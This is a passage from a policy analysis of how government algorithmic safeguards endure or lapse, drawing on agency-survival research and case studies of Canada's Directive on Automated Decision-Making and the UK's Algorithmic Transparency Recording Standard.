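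Counts of closures miss cases in which an agency survives but loses powers, as Britain's Food Standards Agency did. The Labour government set it up in 2000, and after the 2010 election press reports suggested that the new coalition might abolish it. The coalition kept the agency, but ministers took back responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food is what it is sold as. When horse meat later turned up in beef ready meals, the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes.

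Greasley and Hanretty also left out executive agencies, which deliver services and have less independence from ministers. A survival analysis of these agencies from 1989 to 2012 found that ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Meeting its targets did not affect an agency's risk of closure, and the replacements performed no better. The two British results are compatible, since a minister can close an agency that a colleague from the same party created. The unit that runs an algorithm register usually sits inside a ministry, so executive agencies are probably the better guide to its prospects, and a reshuffle may threaten it more than an election does.

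Advisory committees had nearly twice the termination risk of executive bodies and non-ministerial departments, and bodies that represented users or interest groups had about twice the risk of regulators. An ethics panel that only gives advice is therefore at greater risk than a regulator with a budget and legal duties.

### Design at birth and the dangerous fifth year

Lewis's findings suggested that legal form shields a young public body from political interference, whereas older advice to founders was to appoint a strong leader and build a record of good performance. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) then examined how far a body's original design determines its lifespan. Adapting to new circumstances is not a reliable defence. Among 142 independent American federal agencies, those that adapted proactively faced a higher risk of closure, possibly because agencies in trouble are more likely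 to try something new. Not changing brought no significant benefit.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an American agency's risk of closure rises at first, peaks about five years after its creation and then falls. In their account, a new agency may defy politicians or bungle its work, but closing it is irreversible, so politicians wait for evidence before acting. By the time an agency is old, they have usually seen enough to leave it alone.

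Algorithmic safeguards that began in 2019 or 2020 reached their fifth year in 2024 or 2025, the age at which new public bodies are most likely to fail. In the same two years, the United Kingdom and the United States changed governing party and Canada changed prime minister. A safeguard that lapsed within months of one of these changes may therefore have done so because of its age. A fair test would compare it with a safeguard of the same age in a country where the government and leader had not changed.

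### Programmes that need money and laws that need repeal

An agency can close while its work continues elsewhere, so some researchers track policies instead of organisations. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, traced American federal programmes after Congress created them and found that restructurings and terminations were common. They argue that a Congress is most likely to change, cut or end a programme when the party make-up of that Congress differs greatly from that of the one that enacted it. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that the data covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and that such changes were more frequent when control of Congress switched parties. Programme terminations spiked in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency.

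The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found much greater persistence in policies that American states had put to a referendum. Using a regression discontinuity design, he traced the later histories of more than 800 state policies since 1900 whose vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that won 51 percent of the vote probably differs little from one that won 49 percent, so later differences between the two groups should reflect the effect of passing. A hundred years later, just under 80 percent of the narrowly approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrowly rejected ones.

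Defeated policies often passed later, mostly within the first few decades. The 80 percent that survived therefore overstates what the original votes achieved, because about half as many policies would have been in force anyway. Similarly, if a new government keeps a register but would have set up something similar itself, the founders' careful legal drafting deserves less credit than it seems to.

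Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence mainly to people no longer thinking about a question once the vote is over. He found no evidence that policies built up their own support over time, which counts against the policy feedback theory, at least for this kind of law. Policies that directly affected more people, or had more press coverage before the vote, persisted less. Technical rules about how departments describe their software attract little attention, so if the pattern holds, a law requiring a register should rarely be repealed. But he measured whether policies were in place, and officials can ignore a law for decades while it remains on the books, more easily when few people are paying attention to it.

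Spending programmes may fare worse than referendum laws because a law stays in force until somebody repeals it, whereas many programmes depend on Congress to keep funding them. Algorithm registers can be exposed to both repeal and loss of funding. The duty to publish may sit in a law or policy that nobody bothers to repeal, while the staff of the body hosting the register depend on next year's budget. The duty could plausibly survive with nobody left to enforce it, although a register costs so little that a new government would save almost nothing by cutting it.

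### What city departments kept after a trial

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, come closest to measuring neglect. They followed up 73 randomised trials that 67 departments in 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a new or reworded letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler notice to drivers with unpaid fines. From March 2021 they asked every department whether it had used any of the tested versions since the trial. Departments had done so for 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 percent.

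The best predictor of whether a department kept a tested message was whether it already sent one of that kind. Departments kept a tested version in 14 of the 21 cases where the trial had reworded an existing message, but in only 6 of the 52 where it had introduced a new one. This gap of 55 percentage points was five times what a panel of 118 academics and practitioners had predicted. Cities that dropped a new message sent nothing in its place. Rewording a letter that already goes out is easy, but somebody has to decide to send a new letter, and then find the staff and the mailing list for it every time.

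DellaVigna and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. Printing costs cannot explain much of it, because the gap was similar for online messages. Differences in how well cities are run cannot either, because the gap also appeared between departments of the same city. It grew slightly, to 60 points, when the researchers controlled for other features of the trials. Something unmeasured could still contribute, such as a department's interest in the problem, which might also explain why it was already writing to people about it.

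Staff turnover had a smaller and less certain effect. Cities kept the innovation 33 percent of the time when the official who had worked on the trial was still employed, and 19 percent of the time otherwise. DellaVigna and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant. The percentages fit 14 of 42 trials and 6 of 31, which gives the difference a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 34 points. Keeping the responsible staff may still matter, but the evidence supports only the claim that fitting into an existing routine mattered more.

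Departments were only slightly more likely to keep versions that had clearly worked (30 percent) than those that had not (25 percent). When the researchers asked city employees what would most help departments adopt successful messages, priority from decision-makers came ahead of funding, staffing and training. A new mayor or department head could change that priority, but the researchers did not test a change of mayor as a predictor.

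For a register, the equivalent of an existing letter is a form that officials already have to complete, such as a purchase approval or a privacy assessment. If the register entry is a few extra fields on that form, officials should keep submitting entries when the minister changes. A separate return that the register's host has to request each year is more like the new letter. The exact percentages do not apply to registers, because rewording a letter takes an afternoon and is uncontroversial, while completing a full register entry takes much longer and may invite criticism.

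### Applying the findings to algorithm registers

A register is usually a duty on many departments, a website and a small team, each of which can fail separately, rather than an organisation. Lewis left out advisory bodies, offices too small for the federal directory and support offices common to every department, which would exclude nearly every team that runs a register. He also found that having a separate line in the budget, his measure of size, made no significant difference to how long an organisation lasted. But he studied only organisations large enough to be listed, so this result may not hold for a team of five.

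The studies also differ in which forms of lapse they would record as an ending.

| Form of lapse | Lewis | Greasley and Hanretty | Freitas-Groff | DellaVigna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the policy is repealed | Yes |
| Absorption | Only if name, location and functions all change | Yes | No, if the policy stays in force | No, if the message still goes out |
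| Neglect | No | No | No | Yes |
| Narrowing | No | No | Not if a version of the policy remains | Not if one tested version remains in use |
| Non-start | Outside the sample | Outside the sample | Probably not | Outside the sample |

The agency studies are most useful on oversight bodies, because these can close in the ordinary sense. The study of city letters is a better guide to how registers and impact assessments are neglected, although letters are very different from algorithms. None of the four studies helps much with how safeguards are narrowed.

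Some findings seem robust enough to guide expectations for algorithmic safeguards. A statute should lower the risk of formal closure, and advisory bodies should close sooner than executive ones. Work that fits into an existing routine should last longer than work that needs a fresh decision each year. The size of the party effect is much harder to generalize. It was large for American agencies and absent for British arm's-length bodies, and few algorithmic safeguards are as clearly tied to one party as the agencies that American presidents fought over.

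Repeating Lewis's analysis on registers would not settle the matter, because too few have closed. A study would need about 120 closures to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 67 percent rise in risk. That figure comes from a standard formula for planning survival studies, and assumes a 5 percent significance level and roughly half the years falling under rival governments. The 2024 survey listed only 83 repositories, of which about 4 percent were deactivated.

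Register entries are far more numerous, and a researcher can track whether each one survives from year to year. But entries under the same government are not independent, because one instruction from central government can remove hundreds of them in a week. Data on 3,000 entries across a single change of president therefore still provide evidence from only one election.

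## Canada: a directive kept in force by scheduled reviews

The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for federal departments, issued Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The board's civil servants, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, have reviewed it four times since. The directive is useful evidence because its long official record covers three general elections, a change of prime minister and at least six ministers in charge. It is only one safeguard in one country, so it adds almost nothing to the statistics.

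### Four reviews in six years

Officials began drafting the directive in October 2017 and launched it on 4 March 2019, according to the Government of Canada's timeline *Progress on AI in government*. Jane Philpott, who headed the Treasury Board, resigned from cabinet the same day over an unrelated scandal, four weeks before the directive took effect. Departments then had a year to prepare, and the rules apply only to systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

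Until 2023 the directive called for a review every six months. The table combines the official timeline with consultation slides from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| Review | Prime minister | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2020–21 | Justin Trudeau | Amendments of April 2021, which clarified duties and strengthened transparency |
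| Second, 2021–22 | Trudeau | Guidelines on interpretation, with no change to the text |
| Third, 2022–23 | Trudeau | Amendments of April 2023, which widened the scope and added rules on bias testing and data |
| Fourth, 2024–25 | Trudeau, then Mark Carney | Amendments of June 2025, which strengthened senior accountability, testing and monitoring |

The third review changed coverage the most. Until then the directive applied only to services for people outside government, so a department could screen its own job applicants by algorithm without an assessment. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a 2022 staff report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, recounts complaints about this gap from ministers' offices, academics and journalists. News stories about automated shortlisting for executive posts intensified the complaints. In April 2023 the Secretariat extended the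 rules to hiring, performance management and security screening, according to the Government of Canada's notice to departments, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The disclosure theory would predict this sequence, in which bad publicity leads to tighter rules without a change of government.

The fourth review is the best evidence on turnover, because the prime minister changed during it. The Secretariat's planning page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, scheduled consultation until 8 January 2025, approvals over the winter and publication in late spring. Trudeau announced his resignation two days before the consultation closed. Carney took office in March, won an election in April and put a new minister, Shafqat Ali, in charge of the Treasury Board in May. The amendments came out on 24 June, a few days after the late-spring target.

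The new government may have influenced the content of the changes even though they came on schedule. The official summary of the final changes matches the main themes of the draft that officials circulated in November 2024, under Trudeau. However, the summary does not mention a list of unacceptable uses, including emotion recognition and social scoring, that officials had proposed for a companion directive. If the new government changed anything, it was most likely that list.

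Departments apparently had until June 2026 to make existing systems comply with the new text, a one-year grace period like the one that followed the 2023 amendments. The passing of that date does not show that they complied. Updated assessments on the government's open-data portal would be better evidence, as would the annual compliance summary that officials proposed in 2024.

### How a system gets its score

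The officials who want to use a system score it themselves with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Each answer carries points, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat weights the areas very unevenly.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
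| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Measures to reduce risk | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to a raw score. If the project earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points (62 of 77), the department deducts 15 percent from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Level I goes up to 25 percent, Level II to 50, Level III to 75 and Level IV to 100.

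Suppose a benefits department wants software that flags doubtful claims, and the project scores 95 risk points. The raw score is 56 percent, which means Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 80.75, or 48 percent, and the project moves to Level II. Duties increase with the level, and the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive set them as follows.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
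|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation of how the system works | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, for common results | To each person refused a benefit or service | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human role | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
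| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior civil servant | Treasury Board |

The deduction would therefore let the benefits department run its software without a human making the final decision. It can move any project with a raw score between 51 and about 59 percent out of Level III, and let one between 76 and about 88 percent avoid going to the Treasury Board.

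In its published assessment, the immigration department rated its system for sorting overseas visitor visa applications at Level II, in the middle of the scale. The software approves the eligibility part of straightforward applications, and officers handle the rest, including every refusal. Level II requires the department to obtain an expert review, tell applicants about the automation and explain refusals. The department went further than the rules by involving officers, which Level II doesn't require.

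Some features of the scoring favour a low rating. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consults nobody can still earn 87 percent and qualify for the deduction. Officials who do not know an answer must pick the option with the lowest score, so a purchased system can get a lower rating because they know little about it. Level I projects need no outside review, and at higher levels the reviewer can be a contractor that the department pays. Under the draft amendments of 2024, reviewers would examine the assessment as well as the system, so someone else would at least check the scoring.

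### Who can change it and who enforces it

The Financial Administration Act gives the Treasury Board the power to issue the directive, according to the 2021 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Parliament passed the act but never voted on the directive. Bitar and colleagues report that officials asked the Secretary of the Treasury Board, a civil servant, to decide on the 2023 amendments, and that the Secretary had also approved the first set of amendments.

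The government's Chief Information Officer, whose office maintains the questionnaire, can also order extra reviews. Control of the questionnaire may matter more than it appears to, because the points attached to each answer determine how many systems reach Level III. Officials could apparently loosen or tighten the directive by reweighting the questions, without amending its text.

Departments mostly police themselves, and the senior official in charge of a programme is responsible for its compliance. Sanctions range from compulsory training to financial penalties for individuals. By 2022, the Secretariat had not disciplined anybody under the directive, and departments had published only five assessments. Bitar and colleagues attribute the low number to the 2020 starting date, the pandemic and the possibility that departments did not know the rules existed.

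The 2024 proposals suggest that oversight was still thin two years later. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) includes a proposed clause that would require each department to send the Secretariat a signed summary of compliance before launching a system. The Secretariat would have had little need for this clause if it had already been receiving regular reports. Without them, it would learn of an unassessed system only if somebody asked for advice or a journalist found it.

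### What the review schedule contributes

The original schedule called for a review every six months from April 2019, which would have meant eight by April 2023, but officials completed three. Bitar and colleagues explain that departments had published too few assessments for anybody to learn much in six months, and that constant amendments would have made the rules unpredictable. The first set of amendments took more than 18 months to approve, by which time the government's use of AI had changed. The small team was also almost always conducting a review, which left less time to help departments comply. The Secretariat therefore lengthened the interval to two years in 2023.

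The change weakened the safeguard on paper but probably made it more durable, since others are more likely to ignore a rule that the people who wrote it cannot follow. The fourth set of amendments came 26 months after the third, close to the new timetable.

The schedule seems to help modestly by giving officials a standing reason to reopen the text, so nobody has to persuade a new minister to take an interest. This resembles the finding on city letters, where departments kept what they could fit into an existing routine. Reviews also bring in outsiders. More than 30 groups, including the Canadian Human Rights Commission and public-sector unions, took part in the third review. Because the 2023 amendments protect federal employees, the unions would now lose something if the directive disappeared, and in policy feedback theory that kind of stake is the main source of durability.

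Reviews also give officials a regular opportunity to narrow the rules. The 2024 draft dropped the duty to publish government-owned source code because the government had already withdrawn its other requirements to release code. It also deleted the directive's section on penalties, on the ground that the parent policy covered them. Officials proposed these cuts under Trudeau, and the same package added other duties, such as recording complaints and cases in which staff overrode the system.

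It is hard to say how much the review schedule has helped keep the directive in force. A committed team might have maintained both the directive and its reviews, in which case the reviews are more a sign of that commitment than a cause of the directive's survival. Canada has no similar directive without a review clause for comparison. A missed review under a new team would be more informative than the four that have taken place.

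### The bill that never passed

Seeking a stronger legal basis can take years, as the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act shows. Trudeau's government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also covered privacy. The act would have regulated high-impact AI systems in business but exempted federal departments, so it would not have replaced the directive. A House of Commons committee began work on the bill after a vote in April 2023 and was still working on it at the end of 2024.

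The bill lapsed when Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, the day he announced his resignation, because bills that have not passed lapse when a session ends. Members could have revived it in a new session, but the dissolution of Parliament in March, before the election, prevented this. The change of leadership was the immediate cause, although the bill would already have been law if it had passed in its first two years.

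Carney's government could have brought the AI rules back but has not, and its Bill C-36 of June 2026 leaves AI out. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, reported that the national AI strategy published that month includes $2.3 billion in spending but few details on privacy regulation. The directive stayed almost on schedule through the same resignation and election because it did not need parliamentary time. Under Moe's theory, founders who fear their successors should choose a statute, but a statute has to pass first, and a weak or divided government may run out of time.

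### The AI Register

Another safeguard, a register of federal AI uses, survived the change of leader although it was still only a promise. The government had promised it in an AI strategy for the public service, published on 4 March 2025, ten days before Carney took office. Ali published the first version on 28 November, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presented it as a way to reduce duplication and help departments plan. Those aims suited a prime minister who had campaigned on using AI in the public service, as Medicine Hat News (2025) noted. A government that finds a register useful for its own planning has a reason to keep it, though perhaps less reason to include details that would mainly help critics.

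The register listed 409 systems at 42 institutions, ranging from early research to full deployment, according to BABL AI's *Canada Launches First-Ever Public Register Tracking AI Use Across Federal Government* (2025). Officials had compiled it from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and replies to access-to-information requests. This was a quick way to start, but it did not get departments into the habit of reporting new systems, which they will need to do to keep the register current.

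The Secretariat called the first version of the register a "minimum viable product", an early release meant to attract comments. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa likewise treats it as a starting point for discussion, not a model of the final register. The government promised a second version by the end of 2026, with information on training data, bias, privacy and measures of success. In December 2025 the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, a public progress tracker, listed the second version as "Not started". Consultation ran from January to March 2026, and by June the government was reporting "Substantial progress". The second version does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. If the government misses its deadline, the first version will still be online, so the register is more likely to lapse through neglect than through removal.

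There are far fewer published impact assessments than register entries. The total has grown from five in 2022 but still seems to be in the dozens, and even 40 would be less than a tenth of the 409 entries. Most of that gap probably doesn't reflect non-compliance, because most registered systems fall outside the directive. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules cover only systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A tool that screens résumés or scores a benefit claim needs an assessment, but a spam filter, a research prototype or a chatbot that points visitors to web pages does not.

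The directive also excludes national security systems, as well as systems from before April 2020 that a department has not significantly modified. The Canada Revenue Agency falls outside it because of the statute that created the agency. But the directive covers simple rule-based software that most people would not call AI, so some systems that need an assessment may not belong in an AI register.

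A fair measure of compliance would count only the registered systems that need an assessment. If 60 of the 409 needed one (a hypothetical figure) and 40 had one, compliance would be two-thirds, not a tenth. To calculate the true figure, an outsider would need to know each system's age, stage and role in decisions, and the register omits much of this information.

### The leader has changed but the party has not

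In December 2025 Michael Barrett, a Conservative member of Parliament, asked a witness at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics what reforms would "insulate our AI oversight as a country from political cycles". His example was the new post of minister for AI, which a later cabinet might drop.

The witness was Vas Bednar, managing director of the Canadian SHIELD Institute, a policy research group. She proposed starting with "knowability", meaning that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, such as a government chatbot that answers questions about immigration. She did not suggest any institutional reform before the chair moved on. Her answer may still be relevant, since people who know that software handled their case are more likely to object if the explanations stop. Barrett's worry applies less to the directive than to the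 AI minister, because the directive belongs to the Treasury Board, which dates from 1867 and which no government is likely to abolish.

The Liberal Party has formed every federal government since 2015, so no rival party has ever inherited the directive, though it has survived a new leader and several new ministers. A Conservative government could cancel it in weeks. Barrett's question in committee is slight evidence that his party sees some value in stable oversight, but it isn't a commitment. The British finding that governments did not single out their rivals' public bodies is also mildly reassuring, since Canada has a similar system.

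Reorganisation may test the directive before an election does. In September 2026 the government announced Digital Transformation Canada, which will combine federal technology functions (Kervin, 2026, *Ottawa puts federal tech delivery under one roof*). The November budget set aside $1 billion for AI in departments and services while the government continued to cut the public service by 10 percent by 2029 (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*).

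If the team behind the directive moved into a body whose main job was to promote the use of AI, it would answer to managers with an interest in quick approvals. If it stayed put but lost staff, it would struggle to carry out reviews and check compliance at the same time, as it did in 2022. The next scheduled review is due around June 2027.

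## The United Kingdom: a transparency standard that outlived the units that ran it

The team behind Canada's directive may soon have to change departments, as officials who ran similar safeguards in Britain have already done more than once. Two British safeguards went through the same elections, changes of prime minister and reorganisations, but only one survived. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an expert unit inside government with a board of outside advisers, no longer exists. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the Centre helped to design, is still running, and its public repository has grown from four records to 125.

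### The Centre loses its board, its name and its staff

Theresa May's Conservative government founded the Centre in 2018 to guide the use of data and AI by public bodies and companies. The Centre's review of bias in algorithmic decisions recommended more openness in the public sector, according to the Open Government Partnership. The government then promised action in its open-government plan for 2021 to 2023, which led to the standard.

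The board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation closed first. In *Championing responsible innovation*, a blog post of 26 September 2023, officials explained that the members' terms had ended. They promised to keep seeking expert views "in an agile way", presumably from a wider group and without a standing board. Critics complained that the government had closed the board without announcing it, and the post gives them some support, since most of it is a tribute to the board's work. Only one person in it, board member Professor Marion Oswald, wrote of a "disbanding". She hoped that the Centre would keep its distinct identity.

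The two accounts are compatible. The members' terms ended, but ministers could have renewed them or appointed new members and did neither. A government can close a board this way without publishing a closing notice, so the closure is easy to miss.

The Conservatives both created the board and closed it, so a change of governing party cannot explain the closure. They had, however, changed prime minister three times in between. Rishi Sunak had been in office for eleven months, and in February 2023 he had moved the Centre from the culture department to his new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (the science department). Either the change of prime minister or the move could have left the board without its sponsors. Sunak's government was also preparing an international summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI models, a subject fairly distant from the Centre's work on data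 and bias, so its priorities may have changed. The board had an interim chair, perhaps a sign that ministers had lost interest earlier. Other countries have dropped advisory bodies too, and in Greasley and Hanretty's British data such committees closed at nearly twice the rate of executive bodies.

In February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from its name. Its remit stayed the same, according to a minister's answer reproduced in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business.

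The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit lasted less than a year under its new name. Its last blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), lists where the Labour government sent each part of its work in January 2025. Work on the public sector, including the transparency standard, went to the Government Digital Service, which builds shared online services and sets technical rules for departments. Work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that AI systems perform as their makers claim, joined a new AI Opportunities Unit. The researchers who study public attitudes moved to a digital inclusion team. Staff moved with their work, so this was a case of absorption.

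The split came six months after Labour won the 2024 election, but the change of party probably determined the timing more than the outcome. The Conservatives had already removed the board and the old name. In July 2024, Labour moved the standard's other team, the Central Digital and Data Office, into the science department, which then had two teams working on the same safeguard, and any government might have merged them.

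### What a record contains

The Central Digital and Data Office, then a new unit in the Cabinet Office, published the standard on 29 November 2021. Lord Agnew, the minister responsible, told Parliament that it put Britain among the first countries to make progress on a national standard (Hansard, *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency*, 2021). Publication under the standard was voluntary.

The two-tier layout of the records came from members of the public. Officials and the research firm BritainThinks ran three weeks of focus groups and online discussions with people of different ages, backgrounds and attitudes to government. The participants designed their own transparency measures in a final session, according to Data in government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021). The technical tier can be quite detailed. For example, officials state whether developers used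 each dataset behind a model for training, validation or testing.

The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives examples of the records that departments and councils have published. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency describes a tool that rates garages by their risk of breaking the rules on roadworthiness tests, so that inspectors know which to visit first. Camden Council, in London, describes software that identifies tenants who are falling behind with their rent and may need support. The Met Office describes the supercomputer that produces its weather forecasts. A forecasting computer raises few of the worries that led to the standard, so the total number of records is a poor guide to how many sensitive systems the repository covers.

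Officials have revised the template several times, maintenance that prevents drift and did not require a minister's time. A March 2024 version separated information about models from information about datasets. Version 4, in May 2025, separated the data used to develop a model from the data it works on in daily use, and made the form easier to complete for bought-in tools and for pre-trained models such as large language models.

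### Who must publish, and what they may leave out

The Conservative government announced the duty to publish in February 2024 but lost office before defining it in detail. The Labour government did so that December in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), which cites the Conservative announcement as its starting point. The senior civil servants who run departments approved the scope.

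The duty applies first to 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority. It then extends to the remaining departments and to arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public, such as the prison and probation service. It does not apply to other arm's-length bodies or to any organisation that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover. Councils, police forces and hospitals may publish records but are not required to.

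The duty's test of "significant influence" on decisions is broad enough to cover a tool that only scores or sorts cases for human staff. Officials must publish a record once a tool reaches the pilot stage. Whether a tool needs a record depends more on its use than on the software. Text recognition needs one if it reads application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances, but not if it digitises an archive. Civil servants don't need to publish a record for using a general AI assistant to summarise meetings, and analysts don't need one for models that inform broad policy rather than individual cases. When officials retire a tool, they are supposed to mark its record "Retired" and leave it online.

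Officials decide what to exempt by writing a complete record for internal use and imagining that somebody has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Suppose the record describes software that flags suspicious benefit claims. If officials would release the whole record, they publish all of it. If they would black out the warning signs that the software looks for, because claimants could learn to avoid them, they blur or remove those fields and preferably give the reason. If they would refuse even to confirm that the software exists, they publish nothing. The policy discourages officials from citing commercial secrecy too freely and advises departments to tell suppliers, before they bid, to expect this much openness.

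This applies the exemptions of the Freedom of Information Act without its enforcement. Someone whose real request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal. But nobody outside the department reviews its answer to a hypothetical request, and if officials decide to publish nothing, outsiders will not know that they made a decision. A journalist can still send a real request, but must first suspect that the tool exists.

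The policy also contains no penalty, so a department that leaves out a tool will probably get at most an email from the standard's team. Canada has formal sanctions, but officials there had not used any by 2022.

### From six records to 125

The first batch had four records, which the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells reviewed in *Tech fixes for procurement problems?*, and there were still fewer than ten at the end of 2022. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service reported 59 records and said it had added 53 of them in the past twelve months, which implies there were only six a year earlier. Arriagada and Garrido counted nine in 2024, so either a few early records had been removed or the two counts used different rules. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's site, gives the latest published total.

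| Date | Records | Governing party | Who ran the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Four at first, fewer than ten at the year's end | Conservative | Central Digital and Data Office (Cabinet Office), with the Centre |
| May 2024 | About six | Conservative | The same two units, the Centre under its new name |
| May 2025 | 59 | Labour | Government Digital Service (science department) |
| April 2026 | 125 | Labour | Government Digital Service (science department) |

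Departments and other bodies published about one record every five months in the first two and a half years, more than four a month in the next year, and six a month after that. The change of governing party came near the start of this increase, but the simplest explanation is the duty, which the outgoing party had announced. The team began the rollout in March 2024, four months before the election, and asked each organisation to map its tools, which took time. In November 2024 a Labour minister reported only that departments were still drafting records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A batch of 14 new records followed by early January. The OECD article dates the duty to 2025, which is too late for the announcement but close to when departments began to comply in large numbers.

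The duty is only part of the explanation. In the months before May 2025 the repository gained 26 records from central government and 10 from councils and devolved administrations, which were not obliged to publish. The team's help with drafting, or the example of other bodies, seems to have mattered as well.

Labour also set a target and met it. By December 2025 departments had published records for every tool covered by the duty that they had identified by that March, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, part of the government's digital roadmap. The claim does not cover arm's-length bodies, which run many frontline services, or tools that departments introduced or discovered after March. It also depends on each department's own search. Nobody outside government can work out what share of the relevant tools the 125 records represent, because there is no independent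 list to compare them with.

Even so, the standard did much better under a new governing party than under the one that created it. Both parties wanted to be seen as competent users of AI in public services, and neither had much to lose from a register of tools that departments had chosen to list. A government that inherits a cheap and mostly uncontroversial safeguard can get credit for completing it. This fits de Figueiredo's truce between rival parties, although a single case cannot show that fear of retaliation played a part.

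### The 2026 break-up

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Labour stayed in power, but the change of leader brought a larger reorganisation than the 2024 election had. Burnham abolished the science department and divided its work among three others. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, now called the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Science and innovation went to the business department.

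The fact sheet does not mention the transparency standard, which could belong to either of two departments. Its team had been part of the Government Digital Service since January 2025, but its subject, AI in the public sector, is now the Cabinet Office's responsibility. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* reports that an internal document, which the science department confirmed, sent the Government Digital Service to the culture department along with its product teams and digital transformation group. The standard's team most likely went with them, but this was still uncertain in early August. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reports that Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the three cabinet ministers that the distribution of teams "remains unconfirmed".

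If the team is in the culture department, the officials who encourage departments to use AI and those who make them publicly describe how they use it now answer to different ministers. This could help, because the team no longer sits beside people whose job is to speed up adoption, but it could also leave the team without leverage. In *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled*, published in Computer Weekly, a member of the House of Lords argues that the Government Digital Service could impose standards on reluctant departments only because it was close to the centre of government, and that it will now have no more authority than any single department.

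The standard's history is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. While the Central Digital and Data Office ran the standard from the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, it collected about six records in two and a half years. Nearly all the others date from after the team moved to the science department. The binding rule and the staff who followed it up seem to have mattered more than which department housed the team, although the rule was perhaps easier to agree while part of the team was still at the centre.

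Disruption is probably the greater danger. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in *Rewiring the state* (2026), published seven weeks before the break-up, that delays from the July 2024 reorganisation, together with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung" the government's digital plans (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). It thought the Cabinet Office should have kept the Government Digital Service, but that moving it back at that stage of the parliament was unrealistic. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the government's AI incubator, complained that staff had finished changing laptops after the last reorganisation in the same week that Burnham announced the next one. The transparency team still met its December 2025 target, which suggests that a small team with a clear list of tasks can get through a move better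 than a large programme can.

The July 2026 changes came close to being a reorganisation without a change of party or responsible minister. Ian Murray, who had answered Parliament's questions about the standard, is now a minister in the culture department, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. There seems to be no published total of records later than April 2026 to show what happened afterwards.

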